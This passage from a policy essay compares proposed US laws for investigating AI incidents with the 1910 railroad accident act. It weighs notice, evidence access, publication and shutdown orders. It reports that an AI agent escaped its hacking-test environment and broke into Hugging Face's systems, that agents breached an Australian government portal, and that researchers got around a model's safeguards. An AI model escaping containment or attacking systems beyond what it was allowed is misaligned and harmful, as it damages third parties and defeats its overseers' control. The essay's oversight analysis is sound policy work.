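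After a shutdown order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of its activity). The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* presents record-keeping as a way to learn from failures. But the on-site inspections that follow an order check whether the company obeyed it, so an inspector could confirm that the model was off without investigating why it had misbehaved.

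The most ambitious plan is Ortega's (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then examine the model, including some of its internal workings, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

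Ortega's definition covers near misses, because an event can disprove a safety claim without hurting anyone. But each company would write the claims used to judge its own incidents, so vague claims would lead to fewer reportable incidents than precise ones. Ortega would also have one agency investigate incidents and make the rules, as the old Commission did for train control. Aviation splits these jobs between the NTSB, which investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which makes the rules.

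Three other proposals would do less. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" to develop tests and best practices, but it would not investigate incidents. Companies could report incidents voluntarily. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require notice to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. An amendment from the House Science Committee (2026) would have a federal standards agency hold talks on voluntary reporting.

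| | 1910 Act | Markey's board | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ortega's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts an inquiry | The Commission | The board | Nobody, for a single incident | DHS, to check an order | Government agency |
| Access to evidence | Witnesses, records, "all reasonable facilities" | Witnesses; own forensic staff | Short report to government; wide access for private checkers | Preserved weights and telemetry; site inspection | The model, some internal workings, documents |
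| Subpoena | Yes | Yes | No | Inspection after an order | Legal right of access |
| Publication | Cause and advice, if the Commission chose | Sponsor promises "a full accounting" | Redacted audits; yearly incident summary without names | Report to Congress | Mainly informs the agency |
| Duty to respond | None | Johnson mentions none | None to the government; rules may require some fixes | Confirm that the order was carried out | Must make the improvements |
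| Remedial power | None | None | Commerce can suspend a model | DHS can slow or shut down a model | Agency can order new safeguards |
| Independence | Fixed terms, but also a regulator | Five Senate-confirmed members, at most three from one party | Official chosen by the Commerce Secretary; checkers hired by developers | Cabinet department | One agency investigates and orders |

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Whitford (2026) reported in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* that on September 1 Trahan urged a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act. AIP's tracking page for Warner's bill, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), listed no cosponsors.

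There is some bipartisan interest in starting again. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate AI safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI safety caucus on November 19, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026).

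### Where the railroad comparison could fail

The Commission could find patterns because railroads kept having similar wrecks. Its inspectors traced 23 of 47 early collisions to the train-order system. AI investigators will probably have fewer serious cases, and the cases will vary more. If one kind of failure causes a tenth of all serious incidents, an investigator who examines 47 cases has a 96 percent chance of seeing it at least twice, but one who examines five has an 8 percent chance.

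An investigator with only five cases needs to learn from each one, which is a good reason to compel evidence in every serious case. Having so few cases is also a reason to be careful with binding orders, because a rule based on two incidents may not fit the third. But the known incidents of 2026 are less varied than one might expect. Several began with a test from which a model could reach live systems, so a rule about containing tests would already have a fairly solid basis.

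The biggest difference is that an AI incident, unlike a train wreck, may not be public. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and the Australian prime minister said the company did not notify the government until September 10, in a message to a general inbox, according to Johnson. An investigator who relied on notice from the company could not have started work until more than two months after the breach.

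In the comparison with railroad accidents, the strongest reason for compulsory notice, preservation and access is that companies hold the evidence about AI incidents. Using these powers would also disrupt operations less than in a railroad inquiry, because investigators can copy logs without blocking a main line.

Models also change much faster than railroad equipment did. Railroads ran wooden cars for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months, so an order about one model or monitoring tool could be out of date before disputes over it are settled. Fast replacement also makes it easier for developers to make changes voluntarily. This weakens the case for detailed permanent orders, though rules on how companies test and contain their models should last longer.

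An investigator's advice could take effect too slowly in an emergency. Unlike a cracked rail, which was dangerous in one place, a flaw in a model is present in every copy at once. If a widely used model began attacking other systems, somebody would need the power to stop it that day, whether or not the developer had been persuaded to act.

National security secrecy is harder to judge, because McChord's system depended on publicity but an investigator can't publish working instructions for an attack. Warner's board could close its meetings to discuss classified information, security flaws or proprietary business information. A company can refuse a recommendation without embarrassment if the public can't read it, so secrecy strengthens the case for binding orders on the subjects it covers.

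Orders that rest on undisclosed findings have their own problems, as Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and a related model after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

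The government therefore already has some remedial power over AI models, through a law that Congress did not write for that purpose. Whitford reported that Trahan called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", and that description seems fair on this evidence. A published finding would have let others judge how serious the flaw was and whether a narrower measure could have dealt with it.

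### The Hugging Face breach under two laws

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test case because it was serious, involved two companies and injured no one. During an internal test of hacking ability, an agent that combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on July 21, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

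If an AI version of the 1910 Act had been in force, OpenAI's monthly report would not have been due until August 30, but an investigator could have started from Hugging Face's announcement on July 16. Investigators at Western Springs knew which railroad owned the mail train. In the AI incident, the public did not yet know whose agent was involved, so an investigator might have spent five days without knowing which developer to subpoena.

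People would also have argued about whether the law applied, because the 1910 Act covered accidents that caused serious injury or serious property damage, and a break-in to a computer system need not damage anything. Lawmakers could easily fix this by adding unauthorized access to the definition.

If the FRONTIER Act had been fully in operation and OpenAI knew enough by July 16, its report would have been due on July 19, two days before its public statement. But the bill does not define "loss of control". OpenAI said the test had prompted its models to attempt advanced attacks, so its lawyers could have argued that the agent followed its instructions, but in the wrong place. That argument is weak because the agent had escaped its test environment, but it might have delayed the report.

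Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, wanted to add language on containment. A clause stating that any escape from a test environment counts as a loss of control would settle the question.

The older law does better on evidence at first. An investigator could have subpoenaed both companies, compared Hugging Face's logs with OpenAI's transcripts and questioned engineers from both under oath. But the inquiry would probably have stalled over the unreleased model. OpenAI could have argued that "all reasonable facilities" covered its records but not running a secret model hundreds of times. The 1910 Act had no penalty for refusing, so the investigator would have needed a court's help. Nothing in the Act would have stopped OpenAI from deleting or changing the model in the meantime.

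Under the FRONTIER Act, an investigation would have stalled earlier. A developer's incident report has to contain only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation. OpenAI's verifier could have examined the unreleased model and questioned staff. But verifiers assess a company's safeguards in general, at least once every six months, so the verifier might not have reported until January 2027. It would also have had no right to Hugging Face's records, which could show what the agent did after it escaped.

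Under the 1910-style law, the investigator could have published a cause and recommendations, perhaps within a couple of months if OpenAI cooperated. The FRONTIER Act would have kept OpenAI's incident report confidential. Congress would eventually have received a yearly summary without names, even though both companies had already identified themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, one lawmaker said at the bill's introduction that an incident like this "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", but the bill's reporting rules would keep much of it confidential.

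Neither law would have guaranteed a good response from OpenAI. The company promised to strengthen "containment, monitoring, access controls, and evaluation practices", CFO Dive reported. Under the 1910-style law, it could have read the investigator's recommendations and said nothing more. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act might have recommended specific fixes, and regulations could have made some compulsory. An emergency order would have been hard to justify once the agent had stopped, because the Secretary must find that a catastrophe is imminent.

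Ortega's plan has a different gap because it covers only publicly released models. This agent was running in an internal test and included a model OpenAI had not released. Ortega notes that developers could also write security cases for internal use, and the breach is a good reason to require them.

### Objections to an investigation authority

**Cost.** A small board would cost little compared with what the largest developers spend on AI. With 60 staff at $350,000 each, including offices and computers, it would need $21 million a year. To be in the FRONTIER Act's top group, a developer must have spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, more than 150 times as much. The burden on small developers is a more serious concern, because senior engineers who spend weeks answering questions can't do their other work. The board could limit this by opening full inquiries only into serious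 incidents.

**Duplication.** White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members at a House hearing on December 2, 2026 suggested existing laws might be enough to deal with AI-driven cyberattacks. Police and regulators can investigate a hack, but they do so to decide whether somebody broke the law, and they can close a case without telling other developers what went wrong.

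Duplicate reporting is a fairer complaint. If Congress passed all three main reporting bills, a developer might have to report one incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and again within seven days, and to DHS within 15 days. One form with one deadline would solve this. The 1910 Act is a decent model, since it dropped accidents from the railroads' annual reports when it expanded the monthly ones.

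The FRONTIER Act would reduce duplication by barring states from adding their own rules on incident reporting, audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. But if the federal office proved weak, states could not compensate with stronger reporting rules. In 1910 Congress instead told the Commission to work alongside state investigators when convenient, so a second group could examine the same wreck.

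An investigation office that stored model weights and details of unpatched security flaws would attract spies and thieves, and government departments do get breached. The Office of Rep. Moran says its reporting bill would protect sensitive and classified information, but legal protection does not stop hackers. Investigators should examine model weights on the developer's own computers and take away only test results. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. Investigators could not accept limits on notes and copies for transcripts and staff messages, because without their own notes or copies they could not later prove that a record had changed.

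**Delay.** A report that takes two years may describe a model nobody uses anymore. Investigators can address this by publishing in stages. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary account of the facts after about a month and can make urgent recommendations before it finishes. The Commission completed its whole Stamford report in 25 days. Companies also worry that an inquiry will delay their next release, but it need not if investigators have copies of what they need and nobody has found an emergency.

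The objection that blame could become politicized has the least satisfactory answer. Markey's bill would limit any party to three of the five seats and prevent the board from assigning legal fault. But members would serve five-year terms, so if one term ended each year, a President could choose a majority of the board within three years. A board could also treat a company unfairly without blaming it, by investigating its minor incidents and overlooking a competitor's major ones.

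Required inquiries would help more than party limits. Congress could require an investigation whenever an agent gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems, and require the board to publish its reasons for declining any other serious case. An official in a cabinet department would be more exposed to pressure than the board. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Act's Under Secretary, unlike all the other under secretaries of commerce, would not need Senate confirmation. The essay describes this as probably a drafting accident, so it may be easy to correct.

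### Advice, public answers and orders

If investigators can only give advice, developers will probably make the cheap changes quickly and describe the expensive ones as work in progress. General commitments can also be hard to check. After the breach, OpenAI promised to strengthen containment, and almost any improvement would count as doing so. A recommendation that agents have no route to the public internet during hacking tests would be much easier to check, and a developer's refusal would be easier to notice.

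A duty to answer recommendations publicly would go further. The developer could still refuse a recommendation, but it would have to explain why. Federal law already imposes a similar duty on the Secretary of Transportation, who must respond to each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for any refusal.

That duty has not been enough to get the NTSB's advice adopted. The Federal Railroad Administration, which is part of the department, has fully carried out very little of it. Companies may respond better than a regulator does because they have customers and insurers to worry about, but they would still often respond by politely putting off the changes.

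The duty to respond to recommendations would work better with a fairly strict format. Within 60 days, a named executive would have to choose one of four answers: the company already does what is recommended, will do it by a stated date, will do something else that achieves the same result, or refuses. Each answer would need evidence or reasons. The investigator would publish the answers, with security details removed, and check a sample of the claims. Companies would be fined for failing to answer or making false statements, but not for refusing. A company in the United States might still challenge the duty in court as compelled speech, so the law should require facts and decisions, not an admission of fault.

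Every frontier developer should have to answer each recommendation, including developers that had no incident. Ten recommendations to five developers would produce 50 answers, few enough to fit in one table. If four companies accepted a recommendation and one refused, customers would know which company to question. If all five refused for the same reason, the recommendation might be a bad one, or the change might cost each company too much unless its competitors had to make it too. An independent engineer could help Congress tell which, and if competition was the obstacle, there would be a good argument for a binding rule.

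Developers would obey most binding orders quickly, though the size of the penalty matters. Roll Call reports that ignoring a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act could cost up to $20 million a day. A developer barely above the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold would take in about $4.6 million a day, so it could not ignore the order for long. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day and could afford to ignore the order for a week while its lawyers fought it. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties for willful violations would probably worry its executives more than the fines.

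Companies may also restrict more than an order requires, as Anthropic did when it cut off all its users to comply with controls on some of them. The official who issues an order should therefore specify which uses may continue and ask the developer how precisely it can comply.

A less visible drawback of the power to issue orders is that companies may report less. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, developers would report incidents to the same department that could shut down their models. A company unsure whether an odd event was a "loss of control" would have a strong reason to decide that it was not. This is the best argument for giving investigations to a separate board like Markey's and leaving emergency orders with a department. Companies would still have some reason to hold back, because the board would have to warn the department at once if it found an immediate danger. But ordinary reports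 would no longer go directly to the department that could shut down their models.
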